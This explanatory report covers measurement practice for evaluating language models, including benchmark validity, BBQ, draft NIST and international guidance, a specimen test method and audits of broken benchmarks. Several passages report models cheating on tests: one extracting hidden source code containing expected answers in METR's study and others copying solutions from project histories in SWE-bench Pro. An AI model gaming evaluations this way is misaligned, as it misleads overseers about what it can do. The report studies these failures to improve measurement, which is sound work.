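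Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall score as the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

### How a scoring convention changes the quantity

How evaluators treat awkward cases can matter more than everything else in a test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three conventions.

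| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None stated |

The three ways of scoring cheating measure different things. Counting cheating as failure gives the length of task the model can complete within the rules. Counting it as success gives the length of task it can pass by any means. Excluding attempts that involved cheating bases the result only on the remaining attempts, which left METR without data for several informative long tasks.

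The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and the interval of 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other two estimates. The interval covers the statistical uncertainty under one convention, but not the uncertainty about which convention to use. Metrologists call the latter definitional uncertainty, and here it was larger than the statistical uncertainty. METR considered none of the three values robust. A laboratory can avoid part of this problem by choosing its convention before it sees any results.

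### The parts of responsibility

Responsibility is even less of a single quantity than robustness. It has at least the following parts, and the table gives one possible quantity for each.

| Property | A measurable quantity | What the quantity leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Share of requests forbidden by a written policy that the system refuses | Refusals of harmless requests |
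| Answering harmless requests | Share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the system answers | The quality of the answers |
| Treating groups fairly | Difference in error rate when only the group in the question changes | Errors that affect all groups equally |
| Not inventing facts | Share of factual statements that a stated source supports | Questions that the system declines to answer |
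| Protecting personal data | Share of attempts that fail to extract data from a stated set | Data outside the set |

A system can score perfectly on one row by doing badly on another. For example, a system that refuses every request will never help with a crime, but it will also fail to answer harmless questions about kitchen knives. Averaging the rows into one responsibility score would require a value judgement about how many unnecessary refusals are as bad as one harmful answer.

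### Construct validity

A construct is an abstract property that nobody can observe directly, such as fairness or reasoning ability. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) contrasts constructs with criteria, which a tester can measure directly. Accuracy on textbook questions in linear algebra is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. Testers need more evidence as the gap between what they measured and what they claim widens.

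Reviews of the field suggest that many benchmarks lack that evidence. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that very few evaluate abilities rigorously. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. It grouped the criticisms into nine linked problems, including poorly documented data, weak construct validity, commercial pressure, gaming of results, and models that improve so fast that benchmarks soon cannot distinguish them. The summary in the European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025) adds that fairness and bias have no clear and stable ground truth, so benchmarks for them can create a false sense of certainty.

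The JRC review collects arguments and examples, while *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses data to test whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. The team, which includes researchers from Michigan and Stanford, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for abilities and 39 for safety. They sorted the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, then compared the model rankings from each benchmark. If two bias benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in roughly the same order and agree more with each other than with reasoning benchmarks.

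Eight benchmarks were excluded because they separated the models poorly or had formatting problems. Among the rest, safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, and some pairs within refusal, safety detection and bias had correlations near or below zero. Knowledge benchmarks, by contrast, agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as with each other, so the two labels may not stand for separate abilities. Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones came out as distinct properties, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

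The form of a test often predicted agreement better than its subject did. In an analysis that considered both, a shared answer format had about twice the effect of a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Benchmarks that use a language model as grader formed a separate group. Laboratories should therefore treat a change from multiple-choice questions to free answers as a change of measurand until they have shown otherwise.

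### The BBQ bias test

Desai and colleagues closely examined BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias. Companies often publish BBQ accuracy as their only bias result for a new model. In one kind of BBQ question, the text leaves out the information needed for an answer. For example, it may say that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and then ask who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". A model that picks John may have a stereotype about men, or it may reason badly.

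Model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings by reasoning benchmarks more than rankings by other bias benchmarks. The difference in average correlation was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. Rankings by a second bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, were closer to rankings by knowledge tests. To check the method, Desai and colleagues applied it to OR-Bench, which is labeled a test of unnecessary refusals, and the results supported that label over every alternative they tried.

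BBQ's designers distinguished bias from accuracy and also defined a bias score. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which presents a Filipino version of the test, explains that low accuracy on questions with enough information need not mean bias, because it doesn't show which wrong answers the model chose. For questions with missing information, however, the same paper treats low accuracy as a sign of stereotyping, which seems too strong. On 100 such questions, model X might answer "not answerable" 90 times and pick the stereotyped person the other 10 times, while model Y answers "not answerable" 40 times, picks the stereotyped person 30 times and picks the other person 30 times. X is more accurate, at 90% against 40%, but all its errors follow the stereotype, whereas Y's are split evenly between the two people.

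The finding is strong enough to rule out concluding from high BBQ accuracy alone that a model is unbiased, but it doesn't prove that BBQ accuracy has nothing to do with bias. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which raises scores on many benchmarks. BBQ is also a multiple-choice test, and its format may explain some of its agreement with reasoning tests. Weak agreement between bias benchmarks might even be correct, if bias is several different things.

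*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) suggests that policymakers ask what a claim says, what the test covered, and whether the two match. BBQ accuracy is usually used to claim that a model has little social bias. The test covers whether the model identifies missing information and uses the information it has, which overlaps only partly with that claim.

### Verdicts and rates

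The verdict on a single reply, pass or fail, is a nominal property, which means it has no magnitude. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) explain in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* that two nominal values can only be the same or different. Recording a pass as 1 and a fail as 0 doesn't change this, because the numbers are only labels and could be replaced by 7 and 3.

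Counting the verdicts gives a pass rate, which is a quantity with a true zero. Differences and ratios between pass rates are meaningful as comparisons of the share of items passed, but not of robustness itself. It also makes sense to calculate a mean and standard deviation for the pass rate, and to report its standard uncertainty in percentage points.

Bilson and colleagues propose expressing the uncertainty of a single verdict as a probability for each category. For example, a grader might give a reply a 90% probability of being acceptable and a 10% probability of being unacceptable. If these probabilities are accurate, a laboratory can add up the probabilities of being acceptable over many replies to get the expected number of passes. The resulting pass rate then takes into account the uncertainty of individual verdicts.

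Conformity assessment turns a measured quantity into a verdict, the reverse of calculating a rate from verdicts. In Bilson and colleagues' example, a laboratory measures the concentration of mercury in industrial water, compares it with a limit, and declares the sample conforming or non-conforming. A robustness test that ends in a legal decision would convert nominal verdicts on replies into a rate, and then convert that rate into a nominal verdict on the product.

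### An objection from physical measurement, and a reply

Some people will object that none of this is measurement in the way weighing is. Mass exists whether or not anyone has a scale, and two 1 kg bags together have a mass of 2 kg. Robustness has neither property, and even the ranking of two models can depend on the choice of items. Tests borrowed from human psychology are also calibrated on people, so a pattern of answers that indicates a trait in a person may indicate something else in a language model. Bilson and colleagues note that even metrologists disagree about whether "measurement" should cover every type of variable.

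Psychometricians, who measure human abilities and attitudes, have faced this objection for decades. Part of their reply is that a construct can have a testable structure even though it has no unit. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, apply their methods to AI. They start from a table with one row for each model and one column for each item, and fit statistical models to it. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the probability of a pass is

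P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the ability of the language model and b the difficulty of the item. If this equation holds, the better of two language models has the higher chance of a pass on every item, and a harder set of items lowers both scores without reversing their order. The data can contradict it. Models A and B from the refusal example would do so if A kept doing better on some requests and B on others over a large number of trials.

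Desai and colleagues ran such a test, checking for each pair of benchmarks whether one ability per language model predicted the results as well as two separate abilities. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using two abilities improved the score by only 0.012 for ability benchmarks with the same label, by 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label, and by 0.062 for refusal paired with unnecessary refusal. They caution that the assumption of a single ability probably fails for some of the benchmarks. The reply is therefore better supported for abilities than for responsibility, where it matters most to a regulator.

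Another part of the reply requires weaker assumptions. In generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, the tester declares a universe of items and conditions in advance, and the score applies only to that universe. *BiAxisBias* (2026) uses this idea to study bias under varied wordings and makes no claim to a truth independent of the test protocol. Metrologists treat hardness in much the same way. The objection counts against claims about a model's robustness in general, but it has much less force against a pass rate for a declared set of questions and wordings, which two laboratories can both estimate and meaningfully disagree about.

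### A model definition of a measurand

A laboratory could adopt the following definition for robustness to ordinary rewording. The measurand is the share of acceptable answers that a stated system gives over a population of items and their permitted rewordings. In symbols,

μ = E_i [ E_r [ π(i, r) ] ],

where π(i, r) is the probability that the system gives an acceptable answer to rewording r of item i. The inner average (E_r) runs over the permitted rewordings of one item, and the outer average (E_i) over all items in the population. Averaging within each item first ensures that an item with 20 rewordings counts no more than an item with 3. The laboratory can only estimate μ, because it tests a sample of the items and rewordings.

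The formula means little until the laboratory specifies each of its parts. The entries below give an example for a system that answers factual questions.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Exact model version, hidden instructions, filters, software settings and dates of the test |
| Population of items | Short factual questions in English, each with one established answer, in equal shares from ten subject areas |
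| Permitted rewordings | The original wording, and paraphrases with at most two typing errors that leave the established answer unchanged, all with equal weight |
| Attempts | One answer at a time, with no second try and no selection of the best |
| Acceptable answer | One that gives the established answer and nothing that contradicts it |
| Special cases | Refusals, empty answers and answers obtained by cheating count as unacceptable, and the laboratory repeats a request only after a technical fault |
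| Form of the result | A percentage, with its expanded uncertainty |

The definition includes the criterion for an acceptable answer but not the grader. If the grader rejects a correct answer because of its format, the result contains an error, but the measurand stays the same. The definition also excludes deliberate attacks and the worst wording of each question, which need separate measurands. To show how much rewording reduces the share of acceptable answers, the laboratory can report the share for the original wordings alongside μ.

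## Writing a test method that every laboratory can follow

Two laboratories that accept the definition of μ, the measurand for robustness to ordinary rewording, must still make many decisions about how to measure it. If one cuts off replies after 500 tokens and the other after 4,000, they will probably get different scores for the same model. A reference method specifies these choices in writing. Nobody seems to have published a complete reference method for the robustness of language models, but two official guidance documents from 2026 cover parts of one.

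### Two guidance documents from 2026

NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by late November 2026. By then, its AI centre had announced another draft, SP 2400-801, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

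The other document is *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The network completed it in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by AISI, the British member. The document is for third-party evaluators, who test other organisations' models.

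The network builds openly on AI 800-2, and NIST had already noted in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of its own efforts. Because the two documents are not independent, agreement between them is only weak evidence that a practice is sound. The entries for NIST below are based on its announcement and the comment by researchers at Princeton University.

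| Topic | NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | The network's document |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Measuring abilities, though many practices also suit robustness | Measuring abilities with existing benchmarks |
| Agents | Included | Left to other guidance |
| Principles for test design | Comparability, realism, cost control, getting the best performance from the model | Comparability, realism and cost control, with a separate part on getting the best performance |
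| Repeated trials | A setting to balance against cost | Several per item, as far as the budget allows |
| Uncertainty | A practice on statistical analysis, which draws on a NIST guide to measurement uncertainty | Standard errors or intervals with every result |
| Data to keep or share | Test details, results for each item and, as an emerging practice, transcripts | Full logs, kept by the evaluator |
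| Interpretation | A practice on qualified claims | Out of scope |

The network excludes much of what a regulator would want to know about robustness and responsibility. It leaves out red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards, and even automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also leaves out propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and probably include many tests of bias. It mostly covers how accidental changes affect performance on questions with right answers, but gives no guidance to evaluators who write their own items or rewordings. AISI expects the members to turn to agents next.

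In a related complaint about NIST's draft, the Princeton University researchers wanted reliability to become a fifth design principle and repeated runs to be a basic requirement instead of an optional setting. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to address evaluations for certification, which is closer to what is needed under the AI Act.

The more basic limitation of both documents as reference methods is that they mostly list decisions for the evaluator to make and record. An evaluator who follows the network's guidance, for example, documents and justifies the temperature, whereas a reference method would state it. Two laboratories could therefore follow all the guidance and still choose different temperatures.

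ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's draft AI 200-2 as a structured way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Custom evaluations make sense for a hospital or bank that wants to know whether a system suits its own work. An authority that has to compare the scores declared by several providers needs a common test, though it could also ask for a custom one.

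### The clauses of a method

A method begins with its scope, which names the measurand and the systems the method applies to. The scope should also rule out likely misuses. For example, the scope of a rewording test should exclude using the result as evidence of robustness to deliberate attacks.

The next clause identifies the model. It must give more than a name and version number, because several companies may offer the same model, and the network warns that its abilities can differ materially between them. Some providers save memory by storing the weights at lower numerical precision, such as 8 bits per number instead of 16. Others limit how much text the model can take in. The laboratory should record the provider, the precision, the text limit and the dates of the test, and write "not disclosed" where a provider gives no information. It should also record whether safeguards such as filters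 are on. For a product under the AI Act they should normally be on, because users receive the product with them.

The network recommends detecting a badly served model by comparing its results on a small exploratory set of items with published scores. It suggests only 2 to 5 items, which is far too few for this purpose. A model that passes 86% of items will get exactly four out of five right 38% of the time, and a damaged copy that passes 70% will do so 36% of the time. About a hundred items would usually be enough to tell the two apart.

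The clause on items specifies the version of the reference item set and which items to use. A method can supply either rules for rewording the items or a finished list of rewordings. If it supplies only rules, each laboratory will write different paraphrases, and the scores will differ partly for that reason. A finished list brings the scores closer together, but it is only one sample of the permitted rewordings. If its paraphrases are unusually easy, every laboratory will overestimate μ by about the same amount, and comparing their scores will not reveal the error.

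The prompt template is the fixed text around each question. The method should give it character by character, including the markers that separate the user's text from the model's, because wrong markers can make a model perform worse.

Sampling settings include the temperature and any limit on how many of the most probable tokens the software may choose from. Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. The network notes that more effort generally improves performance but costs more. Replies can vary even at temperature zero, so a laboratory that fixes the temperature still needs to run repeated trials.

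A token limit caps the length of a reply. If reasoning counts towards the limit, a model can run out of tokens before it reaches its answer, so the method must specify how to score an unfinished reply. A small program called a parser then extracts the answer from the reply. A model asked how many moons Mars has might reply that astronomers have known of 2 since 1877. A parser that takes the last number in the reply would return 1877 instead of 2.

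The grading clause should be the same for every model. The network accepts differences in how models generate their answers when the purpose requires it, but not differences in scoring criteria or graders.

A clause on exclusions lists the results that a laboratory may discard. Suppose a model answers 860 of 1,000 requests correctly, answers 90 incorrectly and refuses 50. The score is 86% if refusals count as failures and 90.5% if the laboratory leaves them out.

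Logs let someone else check all of this later. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a complete log into inputs (everything the agent receives before it acts), execution (each step, with tool use and errors) and outputs (the final submission and its grading). They say missing context is the most common obstacle to analysis. The network adds that evaluators should keep the logs of any language model used as a grader, record the exact version of the test code, and label each run as debugging, development or final. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that log analysis still lacks a standardised approach, so a method can prescribe which logs to keep more easily than how to read them.

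The last clause of the test method covers the report. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian member of the network recommends giving enough information for others to understand and trust the results. According to AISI, it favours maximum transparency but would withhold sensitive details, such as successful jailbreaks, to prevent misuse and keep test data from leaking. A laboratory could follow this advice by publishing its template, settings and results while keeping most of the test items private.

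### The software that runs the test

A method also has to specify the harness, the software that passes each task to the model and handles its replies. In tasks with many steps, the harness can affect how much of the earlier exchange remains available to the model.

Suppose a laboratory tests a model on interactive puzzles that take hundreds of steps. The model solves 60% of the puzzles with a harness that is the same for all models and passes on only the most recent steps. It solves 90% with a harness that uses features from the model's developer to keep a summary of the earlier steps.

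Both scores are valid. The 60% is better for comparing the model with others on the common harness, while the 90% may be more useful to a customer who plans to use the developer's features. Readers can choose between the two only if the report names the harness. The harness should matter less for short factual questions, because the model doesn't need to retain anything from earlier steps, but a laboratory would have to check this.

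### The same prompt for every model, or a tuned one for each

The choice of harness is part of a wider dispute about standardisation. Some evaluators want identical conditions for all models, while others want to adapt the conditions to each model so that none scores below its real ability. The network calls this adaptation "capability elicitation".

Suppose a laboratory tries two prompt templates on two models. With template 1, model A scores 84% and model B 78%. With template 2, A scores 80% and B 86%. If the laboratory uses the same template for both models, A wins with template 1 and B wins with template 2. If it uses the template on which each model scores higher, B wins by 86% to 84%.

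An advantage of identical prompts is that the result depends less on the tester. Tuning prompts takes skill, time and money, and a laboratory that spends a week on one model and an hour on another will favour the first. A company that tests its own model against a competitor's has a reason to put more effort into its own. Laboratories can also copy a prompt exactly, whereas two laboratories tuning separately are unlikely to arrive at the same one.

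Advocates of tuning reply that giving every model the same prompt favours some models over others, as template 1 shows. The network argues that testing a model with a prompt that works badly for it gives little evidence of what the model could do with a suitable one. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, because an attacker may keep trying prompts after the evaluator has stopped.

Stating the measurand explicitly resolves much of the dispute. Performance with a stated prompt and the best performance achievable with a stated amount of tuning are different quantities, and both are useful. Someone assessing a finished product has little reason to tune anything, because the provider's hidden instructions are already part of the system. Tuning could even distort the result of a robustness test, since an added instruction to ignore spelling mistakes might raise μ even though the product's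 users would never benefit from it.

For comparisons between bare models, a method could standardise how laboratories tune the prompt, instead of the prompt itself. Every laboratory would try the same ten templates on the same practice items, keep the best one for each model, and report the model's score with that template alongside its score with a common template. This suggestion would still put a model at a disadvantage if none of the ten templates suited it.

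### Separate items for tuning and reporting

A laboratory that tunes its template must not report the score from the items it tuned on. Suppose 20 templates are equally good, each with a true pass rate of 80%, and the laboratory tries each of them on 100 items. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 87%, but the winning template will score only about 80% on fresh items. This upward bias is smaller when all the templates share the same items, because their scores are then partly correlated, but some of it remains.

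The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the items into three separate sets, used in this order: a handful for exploring how the model behaves, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for evaluation. Evaluators do not look at the evaluation set until tuning is over. The number of items in each set matters more than the percentages, which are a rule of thumb.

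Splitting a reference item set this way increases the uncertainty of the result. If only a quarter of the items count towards the result, the standard uncertainty from item selection doubles. The organisers of a method could avoid this by issuing a separate practice set and keeping the whole reference set for reporting. They should also keep all paraphrases of a question in the same set. Otherwise, a laboratory that tunes on the practice set has in effect tuned on reference items.

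### Ruggedness testing

Software settings are easier to copy than the conditions in a chemistry laboratory, but some still differ between laboratories. A provider may not disclose its numerical precision or let users set the sampling temperature. Those who write a test method need to know which of these differences affect the results before the method goes into use. NIST's draft mentions sensitivity analyses for this kind of question, according to Princeton University, while the network prescribes no systematic procedure.

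Analytical chemists use ruggedness testing, in which they change several settings by amounts that might occur in practice and see how the result changes. The statistician W. J. Youden promoted a well-known design that tests seven settings in eight runs. The table below adapts this design to language models, using invented scores. In it, 0 stands for a setting's standard value and 1 for its changed value.

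| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 81.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 85.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 76.4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 79.4 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 76.8 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 79.0 |

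The effect of a setting is the mean score of the four runs with its changed value minus the mean score of the other four. For the token limit (C), runs 5 to 8 average 77.9% and runs 1 to 4 average 83.9%, so the effect is −6.0 percentage points. Each of the other settings has its changed value in two runs in each group, so their effects cancel out in this comparison as long as the effects of the settings add up.

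| Setting | Standard value | Changed value | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Prompt layout | Instructions before the question | Instructions after the question | −0.4 |
| B. Temperature | 0 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| C. Token limit | 4,000 | 1,000 | −6.0 |
| D. Numerical precision | 16 bits | 8 bits | −0.4 |
| E. Parser | Program issued with the method | Laboratory's own program | −3.0 |
| F. Software that runs the model | Current version | Previous version | +0.2 |
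| G. Grader | Issued version | Next version | −0.8 |

Suppose the laboratory's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points when it repeats a run on the same items with unchanged settings. Each effect then has a standard uncertainty of 0.6 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.4 points. Changing one setting at a time would also take eight runs, but the uncertainty would double because each effect would be estimated from only two of them.

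The token limit and the parser clearly need tight control here, so the method should fix the token limit and require the issued parsing program. The result for the grader is borderline, and more runs are needed. The other settings can vary within the tested range if the uncertainty budget includes the effect of that variation. Measuring the size of each effect accurately takes a larger experiment.

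Because the design uses few runs, it cannot separate the effect of one setting from certain combinations of others. For example, a short token limit might lower scores further when combined with a strict parser, because an unfinished reply lacks the final line that the parser needs. In this design, that combined effect would look like an effect of the prompt layout. Method developers should therefore follow up any surprising result with further runs. They should also repeat the test on several models, since a token limit that hardly affects a model with brief answers may sharply lower the score of one that reasons at length.

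### A specimen method

The specimen below applies these clauses to μ. Its numbers are illustrative, and no laboratory has validated it.

| Clause | Robustness of factual answers to ordinary rewording, version 1.0.0 |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Estimates μ for systems that answer short factual questions in English. Unsuitable for deliberate attacks, agents or worst-case claims. |
| 2. System | Record the exact version, provider, numerical precision, hidden instructions, filters and test dates. Write "not disclosed" where necessary. Leave safeguards on. |
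| 3. Items | All 500 items of the reference set, 50 from each of ten subject areas. |
| 4. Wordings | The original and four paraphrases of each item, from the issued list. Two reviewers have confirmed that each paraphrase has at most two typing errors and leaves the established answer unchanged. |
| 5. Prompt | The issued template, character by character. Start a new conversation for each request. |
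| 6. Settings | Products: as delivered. Bare models: temperature 0 and medium reasoning effort, where adjustable. Record any setting that the provider controls. |
| 7. Token limit | Products: as delivered. Bare models: 4,000 tokens per reply, including reasoning. |
| 8. Trials | Two replies to each wording, 5,000 in total. Score both and never select the better one. |
| 9. Tuning | None. Use the separate practice set for debugging. |
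| 10. Preliminary check | Test the check model first. Continue only if its score is within the issued limits. |
| 11. Parsing and grading | Use the issued parser and grader. An acceptable reply gives the established answer and nothing that contradicts it. |
| 12. Special cases | Refusals, empty replies, replies cut off before the answer, and answers obtained by cheating are unacceptable. Repeat a request only after a technical fault, and log the fault. |
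| 13. Calculation | Average the ten results for each item (1 for acceptable, 0 for unacceptable), then average over the 500 items. |
| 14. Logs | Keep every prompt, reply and grading decision, with the settings and code version. Label debugging and final runs. |
| 15. Report | State the estimate of μ as a percentage with its expanded uncertainty, the share for the original wordings alone, the details from clause 2, and every departure from the method. |

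## Preparing reference questions and checking the grader

The specimen method for μ depends on 500 questions and a grader that the organisers issue. If 20 of the established answers are wrong, every laboratory's score will be too low by about the same amount. Comparing the scores will not reveal this error, just as it would not reveal that the paraphrases were unusually easy. The organisers therefore have to check the questions and the grader before issuing them. Chemists face a similar task when they prepare the materials that laboratories use to test their procedures.

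### What makes a material a reference material

Suppose a producer wants to help food laboratories check how well they measure calcium in milk powder. It mixes one large batch and fills 1,000 bottles. It then has to show that all the bottles contain practically the same amount of calcium per gram (homogeneity) and that this amount won't change during transport and storage (stability). For a certified material, it also assigns a value, for example 9.4 ± 0.2 g/kg, and documents the chain of comparisons behind it. A laboratory that buys a bottle and measures 10.1 g/kg knows that something in its procedure is probably wrong. ISO 33405 (ISO, 2024) is the general guide to this work and covers homogeneity, stability, value assignment, uncertainty and traceability.

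The established answer to a test question is a label rather than an amount. A companion standard, ISO 33406, *Approaches for the production of reference materials with qualitative properties* (2024), covers properties of this kind, such as the species of meat in a sample. It gives guidance but adds no requirements. Nobody seems to have applied it to questions for language models, so using its conditions here is an extrapolation.

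Homogeneity needs the most adaptation, because bottles of milk powder should be identical while questions have to differ. In the simplest sense, it means that every laboratory receives exactly the same files, which a checksum (a short number computed from a file's contents) can confirm. It matters more if the organisers divide a large set into parts and give different parts to different laboratories to limit leaks. The parts should then be equally difficult. In an annex to the standard, ISO describes a chi-squared test for differences between units, and the same test works for questions. Suppose the organisers split 500 questions at random into five parts of 100, and a model passes 88, 84, 90, 85 and 83 of them. The overall pass rate is 86%, and

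χ² = Σ (passes − 86)² / (100 × 0.86 × 0.14) = 34 / 12.04 = 2.8.

If the five parts were equally difficult, chance would produce a value above 9.5 only 5% of the time, so 2.8 gives no reason to think that the parts differ. However, the test could fail to detect a part that is several percentage points harder than the others, because chance alone gives the score on each part a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points.

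The answer to a reference question can go out of date. The number of known moons of Jupiter changes whenever astronomers confirm another one, and a new version of a software library can make a correct solution to a programming task fail. The organisers can deal with both problems by dating each answer, fixing the software versions and setting a date after which laboratories must stop using the set. Leakage is harder to control. If a question gets into a model's training data, the model may repeat the answer from memory, which makes the question easier even though its text hasn't changed.

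Under ISO 33406, a producer can assign a label based on the documented origin of the material, measurements or expert judgement, and should preferably combine them. For test questions, the answer to a question about a treaty could come from the treaty's text, and the answer to a calculation from two independent programs. Experts working from a written policy should judge whether a request is harmful. The standard uses "confidence" for the reliability of a label because "measurement uncertainty" applies only to quantities. A producer may express confidence as a probability, or in words if it explains the scale. For a question set, a note that five reviewers independently reached the same answer would be more useful than the word "verified".

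Checking a sample of the answers gives limited assurance about the rest. If reviewers check 100 randomly chosen questions and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident only that less than about 3% of the set is faulty.

Chemists sometimes also require a reference material to be commutable, meaning that it responds to routine test procedures in the same way as ordinary samples. Carefully edited questions may not be commutable. A parser or grader that works on clean textbook questions can still fail on the untidy ones real users type, so a laboratory could do well on the reference set and badly on its everyday work.

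### Wrong reference values in two well-known benchmarks

Recent audits suggest that faulty reference values are common even in respected benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro, a widely used test of programming ability, takes its tasks from the histories of real software projects. The model has to add a feature to a program, and small programs called hidden tests check whether it has succeeded, taking the place of an established answer. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined the 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% are broken.

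An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then examined these by running the tests and reading earlier attempts by models, and a researcher made the final decisions. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the total). Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Some hidden tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and some instructions left out requirements or misled the model. Other tests covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete solutions passed. The engineers selected this poor coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

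Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks and not the other 445, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher. The two results are also less independent than they look, because the engineers could consult the filter's analysis after forming their own view.

Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. According to OpenAI, the pass rate of the best models on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes every sound task still has to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some of these passes probably occur because the hidden tests check too little. Others may occur because the model remembers the project's original code, which can pass a test that would reject any other correct solution.

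FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, had similar trouble. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

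The effect on a score is simple to calculate in one case. If a share w of the established answers is wrong, and a model never happens to give one of the wrong answers, then

score = (1 − w) × true pass rate.

With w = 5%, a model with a true pass rate of 90% scores 85.5%, and a perfect model scores 95%. A score well above 1 − w would suggest that the model has learned the faulty answers.

Capable models can help find such faults. The organisers could have several models answer every question, then send human reviewers any question on which the models agree with one another but not with the established answer. This mainly finds errors that make scores too low. To find errors that make scores too high, such as a test that accepts incomplete work, reviewers also need to examine a random sample of the questions that models pass.

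### Leakage, sealed sets and outside scrutiny

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro to replace SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark that OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described as "increasingly contaminated", meaning affected by such leakage. After its audit, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. If the models could read those histories during the test, keeping the questions secret would not have helped. The organisers would have had to remove the answers from the working environment.

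Keeping test data secret does help against contamination. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on unreleased data. Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and model providers submit their models. NIST runs the tests with common metrics and publishes the results with measures of uncertainty. Because the models are sent to NIST, other laboratories never receive the questions.

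AITE started with three tests and results from a single model. The first tasks, listed in NIST's *FAQs*, concern quantum dots, genomics data and video events. NIST describes them as image analysis with models that process both pictures and text, so none is a reference set for the robustness of written answers. The programme is to grow in four phases, eventually to hundreds of datasets and tasks, but has no fixed timetable. NIST warns against expecting results on the current tasks to carry over to new data.

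If a central facility runs every test, no other laboratory can discover a mistake in its set-up. Several laboratories holding the sealed questions could check one another, but each additional copy could leak. Testing online models also risks a leak, because every request sends a question to the company that runs the model. A contract can forbid the company to store the questions or train on them, but the laboratory may have no way to verify that it complies.

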